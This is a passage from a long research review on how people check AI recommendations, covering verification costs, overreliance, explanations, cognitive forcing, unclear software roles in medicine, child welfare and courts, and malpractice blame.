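| **Net change in right decisions** | +0.15 | −2.37 |

With the less accurate system, catching each error takes more than an hour of checking, and the errors a person catches barely outnumber the good recommendations they wrongly reject. With the more accurate system, catching each error takes five and a half hours, and checking does more harm than good because there are so few errors to find.

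If a share *p* of the advice is right, and checking catches a share *c* of the errors but rejects a share *f* of the right advice, checking improves decisions only when (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. The break-even accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *f*), here 0.60/0.63, or about 95 percent. If the advice is more accurate than this, the person would make better decisions by accepting all of it.

The assumption that people reject only 3 percent of correct advice is also optimistic. In the mock intensive-care ward, physicians stopped 83 percent of unsafe advice and 29 percent of safe advice. At those rates, the break-even accuracy falls to 74 percent.

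These sums count both mistakes as equally bad, but often one is worse. With the 99 percent system in the table, checking still does more good than harm if following wrong advice is more than about five times as bad as rejecting right advice. A dangerous drug dose easily meets that condition, and a hospital would gladly spend five and a half hours to prevent one. A company that uses software to sort expense claims would not spend that long to correct one claim.

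Checking takes much less time per error caught if people can tell which recommendations to check. Suppose 20 of the 100 recommendations from the 95 percent system concern unusual cases, and these contain four of the five errors. Checking only those 20 takes 40 minutes and catches 2.4 errors on average, or one every 17 minutes. The checker also wrongly rejects only about 0.5 correct recommendations on average. But to pick out those 20, a person has to know where the system is likely to fail, and most users don't.

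### Accepting everything or ignoring everything

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* calls the strain of constantly validating an AI's output "verification fatigue". People who can't pick out the risky cases can escape it by accepting all the advice or ignoring all of it. Either approach takes no time, but accepting everything lets every error through, while ignoring everything gives up whatever the system could have added.

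Accepting all of a system's advice is sensible if the system is more accurate than the person and no single mistake would do much harm. People can also do this without deciding to. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to list the steps for planning events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Participants could get help from a language model, but the researchers had secretly removed an important step from each of its answers. They warned participants that such systems make mistakes and offered a bonus for the most complete plan.

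In the first experiment, 200 people could see the advice if they chose to, and they did for 81 percent of the events. Plans written with advice were about twice as complete as those written without it. But only 15 percent of the plans with advice contained the missing step, compared with 30 percent of those without. More than half of the plans written with advice closely resembled the model's answer.

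People who ask for help may be worse at planning, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment that randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. This time they removed three steps from each answer. People with advice included 18 percent of the missing steps, while people without it included 25 percent. The advice made people somewhat more likely to overlook the steps it left out, but it still made their plans more complete overall.

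Missing steps are especially hard to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question. To notice one, a person has to make her own plan and compare it with the advice, which uses up most of the time the advice was supposed to save. If two-minute checks caught only 18 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, catching each error from the 95 percent accurate system would take 222 minutes of checking instead of 67. Colombatto and colleagues also found that receiving advice made people more confident in themselves, and confident people have less reason to look for gaps.

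Some people do only a small part of the checking. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians gave the model detailed patient information, but then scanned its reply for a single point that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. This is quick and makes them feel they have checked, but if the model repeats their mistake, they will take that as confirmation.

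A hospital can't easily tell from its records whether doctors are checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used software for detecting pulmonary embolism, the kind of blood clot in Dr. Parker's case. When the software reported a clot, the radiologists agreed 84.1 percent of the time, so they clearly did not accept every positive result. When it reported none, they agreed 97.2 percent of the time. That could mean that they read each scan carefully and found the software was nearly always right, or that they seldom looked closely once it had found nothing.

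The appeal of ignoring all the advice is easiest to see with a tool like the one in Urbanside's breast department. Suppose six of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and a radiologist finds five of them without help. The software marks something extra on 600 of the 1,000 mammograms, and she needs half a minute to look at each. She would spend five hours on the marks and find at most one more cancer. The hospital and the patient would probably think the time well spent. But the radiologist sees hundreds of useless marks for every useful one, and if she ignores the useful one, she may never learn that she missed a cancer.

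People may also make poor use of good advice. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 127 people had to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. People usually perform below the best possible level with such aids because they don't use them enough. According to the paper's full title, they use the aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. So a more accurate system may not improve performance as much as its accuracy would allow.

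Time pressure can push people towards automated advice or away from it. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had people recommend jokes to a queue of customers. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others, and they earned more by working quickly. Some got advice from a good algorithm, some from a poor one, and some had no algorithm. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*.

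Every group would have earned more by working faster, but the algorithm sped people up only when it was good and the queue was heavy. In the other conditions, the time people spent deliberating about the advice helped cancel out the time they might have saved by using it. Participants with the good algorithm and the heavy queue got especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly followed its advice. This worked well because the good algorithm also improved their recommendations. But a heavy queue makes people more willing to follow advice without improving it, and participants with the poor algorithm did slightly worse than those with none.

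The breast radiologists at Urbanside were also short of time, yet they ignored their software. Each group may have chosen the quicker response. In the experiment, a participant who followed the algorithm could move straight on to the next customer. A radiologist who took a mark seriously had to examine it and perhaps call the patient back for more tests, so ignoring the mark was the quickest way to finish the case.

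## Whether explanations make checking easier

Checking takes so much effort partly because people have to judge a system they know little about. An explanation might help by letting them check the facts of the case instead. Suppose software flags a patient as allergic to penicillin. If it also shows the doctor the line in an old hospital letter that records the allergy, she can read it without needing to know how the software works. But if it lists "rash" and "antibiotic" as the words that counted most towards its conclusion, she learns something about the software but still has to find out whether the patient is allergic.

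### Five experiments with mazes

By the early 2020s, experiments had mostly found that people accepted wrong advice at least as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this was not inevitable, because people weigh effort against benefits, often without noticing. They can solve a problem themselves, check the system's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. If checking the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. On this account, explanations should help when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and people should take more care when a right answer is worth more to them.

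Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

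The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Adding a drawing of the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

The next experiment gave the same information in words, such as "left, up, right, up", so people had to trace the route through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation. A smaller experiment made the system's mistakes more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in this version, but only 15 people saw it.

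Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward. In the largest mazes, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to measure how much each person valued the explanation. People valued a drawn route about 17 credits more in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 credits more than a written route.

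The experiment with money is the best evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. The same people did better on equally large mazes when they earned more, so they had been holding back some effort when they earned less. People may also have accepted more wrong suggestions in bigger mazes because they tried to solve the mazes and failed.

The mazes were an ideal case for explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw in its reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't supply such perfect explanations. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check than people doing routine work.

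### Verifying the answer

Also in 2023, Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* proposed more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They argue that it hardly matters whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached that answer. They compare mazes to mathematical problems whose solutions are very slow to find but quick to check. Someone who has a route only needs to follow it and look for walls. If no wall blocks the route, the exit can be reached, but a blocked route doesn't rule out another way there.

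Fok and Weld reviewed published results for 29 decision tasks to see whether people using a system with explanations did better than either the people or the system alone. In five tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, they judged that the explanations let people verify the system's answer, and people using the system did better in all five. They judged that the explanations did not allow this in the other 24 tasks. People using the system did not do better in 21 of these. In the remaining three, people did better with explanations, but they also did better when given only the system's answer and a confidence score.

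Most of the 24 tasks used feature weights, which show how much each fact or word pushed the system towards its answer. A program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime might list age and earlier arrests. The list can't confirm the prediction, because nothing known at the time can. Fok and Weld think in most tasks, no kind of explanation can confirm the answer. Similarly, no explanation of the Allegheny score can show today whether the county will remove a child within two years.

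The split in Fok and Weld's results is probably less clean than it looks. They decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies they classified already had published results. For example, they counted written reasons for answers about long texts as verifiable in one study, where people could interact with the system, and as unverifiable in another, where people could not.

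Feature weights may also help people judge relevance even when they can't verify the answer. A child-welfare worker who knows about a parent's relapse needs to know whether the score already includes it, and she could check this in a list of inputs. Experiments in which the person and the system have the same facts can't measure this benefit.

### Explanations that reveal a fault

Even an explanation that can't confirm an answer might show that the system used the wrong evidence. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw which parts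 of the X-ray had influenced the model.

These explanations made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73 percent clinicians achieved without a model.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
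|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about two points better than those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hanhart and Zohar write that the explanations recovered none of the loss, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the original loss.

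Many clinicians did not know that a model could be biased in this way, so they may not have realised what a highlighted bone meant. A highlight in a sensible place can also mislead. It may show that the model used the lower part of a lung, but not whether the shadow there comes from pneumonia or heart failure.

Highlighting has added little in other tests too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without help, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which regions of the scan had influenced the prediction. Chance could explain the last increase. The same review reports that 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the system to give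 a different answer. They felt they understood these explanations better and trusted the system more, but such ratings don't measure whether they would catch more mistakes.

Hanhart and Zohar also cite a study in which visual explanations of correct advice made physicians more accurate outside their own specialty, while specialists gained little. The explanations may have helped the non-specialists check the advice, or persuaded them to accept it without checking. Either would have improved their accuracy, because the advice was correct.

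### Source passages and written justifications

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with language models, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Contradictions within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. Links to sources worked better, because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

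*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third got a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

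People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. People with the written explanation were also fast, but they accepted more answers and missed more errors. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Someone with the paragraphs could check them and find no mention of Alberta, but a written explanation could include reasons to believe the wrong answer.

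Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for errors might have helped more. The researchers suggest that people may do better with the whole article when an answer is complex, since the three selected paragraphs may not include the one that contradicts it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants a system for checking factual claims. For each claim, participants saw the system's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents it had based the verdict on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

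Participants in every condition rated the documents as the most useful information, but they used the documents less when they also had an explanation. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The people most likely to accept a mistake may therefore have been the least likely to read the evidence against it.

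In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. The participants read the documents and largely ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute time limit. People who have good evidence and time to read it may not need a recommendation.

Evidence may also reassure people who never look at it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which links to sources were associated with less overreliance, although participants opened any of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. They suggest that the sources helped mainly by looking credible. This did no harm in the experiment because the researchers had picked accurate sources, but a language model can cite a respectable page that doesn't support its claim.

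*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, a property it calls error verifiability. In its tests, justifications scored better when they included outside information suited to the field. That fits Fok and Weld's rule, because a justification that only restates the model's reasoning gives people nothing to check the answer against.

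### One more thing to read and judge

An explanation takes time to read, and it can be wrong even when the advice is right. Many explanations of medical software come from a separate program that estimates which inputs mattered most. Two such programs can disagree about the same prediction, so a doctor may have to decide whether to believe the explanation as well as the advice. *VArify* (2026) points out that sources can also take a lot of work to review. It cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even specialists trusted a language model's wrong answers too much when the answers included a helpful-looking diagram.

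In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition sets off the hospital's alarm. For one patient, two methods of explaining the same correct warning gave different reasons. The main factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did.

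Most of the clinicians did not mind the disagreement, as long as the warning was right. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would examine the patient anyway. But three participants worried about confusing factors, and a senior doctor said that information out of context "is sufficient to make me less certain."

Clinicians wanted short, optional explanations that showed things they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure. A nurse saw little value in hearing that a long hospital stay increases risk, since everyone on the ward knows that. Participants also thought explanations would matter most to junior staff and people new to a tool, and less once users had seen it perform well. If so, a hospital could let experienced staff hide explanations, though anyone who stops reading them will miss one that reveals a fault.

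These are opinions about a prototype. None of the participants had used AI for such decisions at work, so they were predicting how they would behave after months of use. Because both warnings they saw were correct, the interviews can't show whether explanations would have helped them spot a false one.

### Making people think before they accept

Explanations are meant to help people check advice, whereas cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by requiring people to give their own answer first. Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses for the same purpose.

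In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice and an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the three "forcing" versions, participants had to click to see the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw it immediately or worked without it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

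| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, the figures imply that people with forcing made less use of good advice. They were right about 67 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72 percent for those who saw the advice at once.

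Cognitive forcing affected effort and liking less than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* states that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not rate the task as harder. Their ratings for trust and liking were slightly lower, but chance could explain those differences.

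Buçinca and colleagues base their case for a trade-off mainly on a correlation. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. Forcing may have annoyed them, but someone who notices that a system makes mistakes also has a good reason to trust it less.

The benefits may also be uneven. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing than people who enjoy it less when the task included finding the best replacement, but only slightly more when it came to just picking the right ingredient to remove.

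A later test by Kokje et al. again found no gain in overall accuracy. In three experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, some people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. These people followed the AI less often than those who saw its answer from the start, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was right about 12 times for every time it was wrong, so rejecting even slightly more of its correct answers could cancel out the benefit of catching its errors.

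When people could request a simple "match" or "mismatch", they followed the answer more often than when it appeared automatically after a disagreement, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. When they requested a score for how similar the faces were, they followed the AI less.

*VArify* identifies a weakness of forcing in general: it encourages people to reflect without showing them where the mistake is. Forcing can help someone who would recognise a mistake on a second look, but it would have done little for Dr. D at Urbanside, who looked again at the child's hand X-ray after a disagreement and found nothing new.

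Answering first may still be worthwhile as training. Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to record their own reading of an image before they see the software's, so that they learn to read images themselves. They cite a randomised trial with written cases in which clinicians were about equally accurate whether they saw a language model's assessment before or after giving their own. This suggests trainees could get the practice without making worse decisions, though the trial report calls its results preliminary.

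### When the conclusion and the reasons diverge

People sometimes agree with a recommendation but not with the reasons for it, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied such cases with 121 people in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. One recommended the choice the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite choice.

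For a parent who puts family first, the first advisor might recommend keeping the time because being present matters. The second might give the same advice, but because refusing the promotion now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third might recommend accepting it because the money would help care for the children.

When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 percent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 percent of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29 percent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear another option defended in terms they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it, so some participants may have preferred the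 choice that supposedly went against their values.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. They were also less willing to use any advisor as its role grew, rejecting all three in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, 27 percent about who should draft a message, and 38 percent about who should act for them.

These dilemmas have no correct answers, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's decision, so the experiment can't show that people are good at spotting faulty reasoning. But reasons help people judge whether advice is relevant, because they show which goals it serves. The parent could follow the second advisor today and get the opposite advice when the bigger offer arrives.

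The reasons also matter more when a person has little else to check. The intensive-care clinicians could tolerate a wrong explanation because they could examine the patient. A parent deciding about a promotion has no comparable test, so they have to judge the advice mostly by its reasons.

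## Confusion about what the system is for

Someone who has checked a recommendation and understood the reasons for it may still not know what to do when it conflicts with their own judgement, because the right response depends on the system's role. A doctor would react differently to a colleague's opinion, an alarm and an instruction from a superior, and the same software can resemble all three.

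### What a disagreement calls for

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a case that Michael Bernstein and colleagues wrote for an experiment on malpractice. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor is considering t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, so a radiologist first checks a CT scan of the head for a bleed. She sees none, but the AI software flags the scan as abnormal.

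What she should do next depends on the software's role. The table also covers the opposite case, where she sees a bleed and the software flags nothing.

| Role of the software | She sees no bleed, the software flags one | She sees a bleed, the software flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Second opinion** | Re-examine the evidence for both answers, and ask a colleague if it is still unclear | Do the same |
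| **Safety net** | Look again at the scan, then decide | Keep the finding |
| **Source of information** | Raise the estimated chance of a bleed | Lower the estimated chance of a bleed |
| **Teacher** | As a trainee, find out with a supervisor who was wrong and why | Do the same |
| **Authority** | Report a bleed unless she can defend refusing | Report no bleed unless she can defend refusing |

A hospital that installs a system as a safety net wants radiologists to look again when the system flags something, but not to doubt a bleed they can see because the system flagged nothing. Radiologists should consider the system's output in both cases if it is meant as a second opinion.

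If she uses the software as a source of information, a flag can change the decision even if she still thinks there is probably no bleed. Suppose she puts the chance of a bleed at 2 percent after her own reading, and a flag multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance to about 17 percent. The treating doctor would want to know about a risk that large before giving t-PA.

Software can become an authority without anyone saying so. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management. A radiologist said that humans still make the final call. But a recruiting director, whose software also only makes recommendations, said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The researchers found that employers often installed such systems to improve productivity or coordination, and that the workers'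 role emerged only afterwards.

A system can also be given two roles on purpose. In Allegheny County, the child-welfare score is one piece of information for most calls, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. This doesn't have to confuse anyone who knows which scores count as the highest.

*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar score, in which managers defined the score's role in some detail. They told social workers that it was meant to complement their judgement, and used examples to train them not to decide on the score alone. Teams heard the full account of a call before someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the investigators who later visited families had no access to it. These rules settled when to use the score and for which decision. The instruction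 to "complement" judgement still left open what to do when the score and the team disagreed, and the teams had to talk until they reached a unanimous decision.

### Why the role stays unsettled

The right role for a system depends partly on its reliability. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed. One program flags 60 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. Its flags are right 87 percent of the time, but about 4 percent of the scans it doesn't flag show a bleed. It would make a good safety net, but a missing flag should provide little reassurance. Another program flags 98 of the bleeds and 180 of the other scans. Only 35 percent of its flags are right, but just 2 of the 722 scans it doesn't flag show a bleed, so it is better at ruling bleeds out. A hospital's purchase of a program may give a radiologist some reason to trust its makers, but unless she knows which kind of program it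 is, she can't tell what a missing flag means or how to use the result.

The software in the stroke case flagged the scan as "abnormal", and the relevance of that flag depends on what the software detects. If it looks only for bleeds, the flag bears directly on whether to give t-PA. If it also reacts to the scar of an old stroke, the flag could be correct without indicating a bleed, and the clinician should treat it only as a prompt to look again. The Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted to know how much weight to give an output next to their own judgement, which is largely a question about the output's role.

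Some programs for brain bleeds avoid the problem by only sorting the queue, so that radiologists read the most urgent scans first. A radiologist doesn't have to agree or disagree with software that only changes the order of her work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study of one such program in everyday use, where the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

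A product that sorts the queue often also displays its assessment of each case. The pulmonary-embolism software in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue, and also displayed a bright orange alert and a heat map over the suspected clot. Overall, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported in the first year and 12 percent in the second. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

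The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert. Those who did this at a moderate rate agreed with 91 percent of the reported clots, compared with 81 percent for those who did it rarely and those who did it most. The researchers suggest that some radiologists bypassed the alerts while others examined them critically. This would fit a tool that some people ignore and others treat as a second opinion, but the radiologists may also have differed in skill or in how much they trusted the software. The drop in rejections is also ambiguous, because radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right or may have started deferring to it.

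### Help for somebody else

In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022) asked emergency physicians at a teaching hospital to try Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses and marks the life-threatening ones. Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never thought of it, and the list was supposed to prevent this. Thirteen physicians used it during the last hour of a shift in which they typically assessed 12 to 15 patients an hour. A researcher typed in details from the triage nurse's note and showed each physician the list on a tablet before they saw the patient.

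In interviews afterwards, all 13 physicians expressed some version of a view the researchers called "Who benefits? Not me." They accepted that the lists could be useful but found it hard to imagine making a mistake that a list would correct. Most recommended the program for less experienced colleagues. Some thought the lists would help trainees consider more possibilities, while others thought trainees should practise coming up with diagnoses themselves.

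They also disagreed about when to see the list. Some wanted it after examining the patient, so that it wouldn't bias them. Others wanted it beforehand, to avoid tunnel vision. In effect, the first group wanted a second opinion on a judgement they had already made, and the second wanted information to help them reach one.

The physicians seem to have judged the program as a second opinion, although its purpose was to list dangerous diagnoses that nobody should overlook. They assumed that the list put the most likely diagnosis first, and they lost confidence when that diagnosis was far down or missing. One complained that the program had suggested intestinal ischemia, a loss of blood supply to the gut, for a 25-year-old with abdominal pain, but a list of dangers will include some unlikely ones. The physicians also did not readily realise that the program had only the nurse's early notes, so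 they sometimes blamed it for missing facts that the patient had not yet mentioned.

Some of their criticism was probably fair, since a long list of implausible diagnoses wastes time in a busy department. But Sibbald and colleagues cite experiments in which such programs made clinicians at different levels of experience slightly more accurate, whether they saw the list early or late. So the critics who said "not me" were probably too confident. The study covers one hospital and an older program. A current language model might make better suggestions, but a physician would still need to know whether its list showed the most likely diagnoses or the most dangerous ones.

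Judges in Pennsylvania reacted similarly to a sentencing tool. It estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending and recommended that judges order a fuller report on people at low or high risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 15 judges, only two of whom regularly consulted the tool. Neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Many of the 15 said that younger, less experienced judges might benefit more.

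All but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool. Some wrongly thought that it showed them risk scores or that they had to do something to generate its advice, which appeared automatically on a form they already received. One judge had wondered whether the advice would come in an email or "a winter weather alert". The advice could also mislead judges about the tool's purpose. The state's sentencing commission wanted to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences, but one judge noted that a request for additional information might make a defendant seem dangerous.

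The judges ignored the tool partly because they were confused about what it was for, but most often because they did not find it useful. None of them wanted to change when they ordered reports, so a clearer explanation would not have made the tool useful to them.

A system's purpose can also become unclear when an organisation uses it for several things. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021) studied a child-welfare agency that used a scoring system to assess foster children's mental-health needs. The state also used the scores to set foster parents' pay, which was higher for those caring for children with greater needs. Of 20 staff members interviewed, 17 readily described the system as the "rate-setting tool". Caseworkers sometimes raised a child's score because the foster parents wanted more money, and foster parents who helped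 a child recover could have their pay reduced.

These workers understood the tool quite well, but using its score to set foster parents' pay had made the score a poor source of information about the child. They had difficulty telling whether a high score meant that the child needed a lot of help or that a caseworker had needed to keep the foster parents happy.

### Whether burden or confusion comes first

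People can be confused about what a system is for without being worn out by checking its advice. The confusion in these studies appeared before people had done much checking. The emergency physicians had used the lists for an hour, and most of the judges had barely looked at their tool. Repeated checking might still cause confusion or make it worse, if people get so tired of evaluating advice that they lose sight of what it is for.

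If nobody has settled the software's role, the radiologist has to decide how much attention each disagreement deserves, as well as who is right. Suppose she and the software disagree about 20 scans a day. In eight of them, she has found something the software did not flag, and in the other 12 it has flagged something she did not find. If she knows the software is only a safety net, she can keep her eight findings without further thought and look again at just the 12, but if it might be a second opinion, she has to reconsider all 20.

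Even so, a clear role for the system does not always reduce the work of judging its advice. The chest radiologists at Urbanside put the most effort into checking their software, perhaps because they knew what it was good for.

In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, one group was told that the system would advise them only on some decisions, and also received fewer recommendations. Either difference could have affected their burden, so the experiment doesn't settle whether explaining the system's role matters. A better test would give two groups identical advice on identical cases, explain the system's role to only one group, and measure burden while they worked. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

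The evidence so far better supports the idea that an unclear role adds to the burden than the idea that the burden causes the confusion. This support is weak because it rests on interviews and on reasoning about how people work. Poor information about a tool's reliability and relevance could also cause both problems. In that case, telling people that the tool is a second opinion would help only if they also learned how good its advice was.

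### Who answers for a mistake

A radiologist who considers rejecting a flag may also worry about who will be blamed if the flag was right. The emergency physicians all opposed putting the diagnosis lists in patients' records. One feared legal trouble if a doctor dismissed a suggestion as unlikely and the patient then came to harm.

Bernstein and colleagues wrote the stroke case for an experiment that tested this kind of worry, published in *Nature Health* in 2026. They recruited 282 adults online to act as jurors and told them that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinary in their profession. In the case, the radiologist reports no bleed although the software has correctly flagged the scan. The patient receives t-PA, the bleed gets worse, and the brain damage is permanent.

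Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing about the flag. The others read that the radiologist had looked once without the software and again after seeing its result. According to AJMC, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) in the first group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) in the second. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33.

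The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the participants were reacting to the procedure. After two readings, they sided with the patient about as often as people do when the radiologist uses no AI. Perhaps they took two readings as a sign that the radiologist had weighed the software's result as a second opinion, while a single reading looked more like ignoring a warning.

Information about reliability can also affect blame. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an earlier experiment, led by Grayson Baird, in which people judged radiologists more harshly for missing something AI had detected. The effect was weaker when participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. AJMC adds that people blame a radiologist less for a wrong conclusion if the AI reached it too. Radiologists therefore have a legal reason to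 agree with the software whatever its official role, which could make it closer to an authority than an adviser.

It is unclear how well these results predict real trials, where jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. Bernstein and colleagues also tested only a case in which the software was right. A hospital that made radiologists read every scan twice might gain some legal protection, but this would add a lot of work, and in the story the second reading did not catch the bleed.

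Some workers have to answer for decisions they did not make. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank staff whose computer systems approved or refused loans. One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could not explain why. The system made the decision rather than advising him, but the customers still expected him to explain it.

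### Separate jobs for the software and the doctor

In July 2025, Rajpurkar and Topol proposed in the journal *Radiology* that hospitals give AI and radiologists separate tasks. They were responding to studies in which AI help failed to make doctors more accurate because the doctors gave it too much or too little weight. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it."

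Agarwal, Rajpurkar and others studied radiologists' use of a program that reads chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the program had a higher AUROC than 78 percent of the 227 radiologists. Its predictions helped most when they were confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when they were uncertain.

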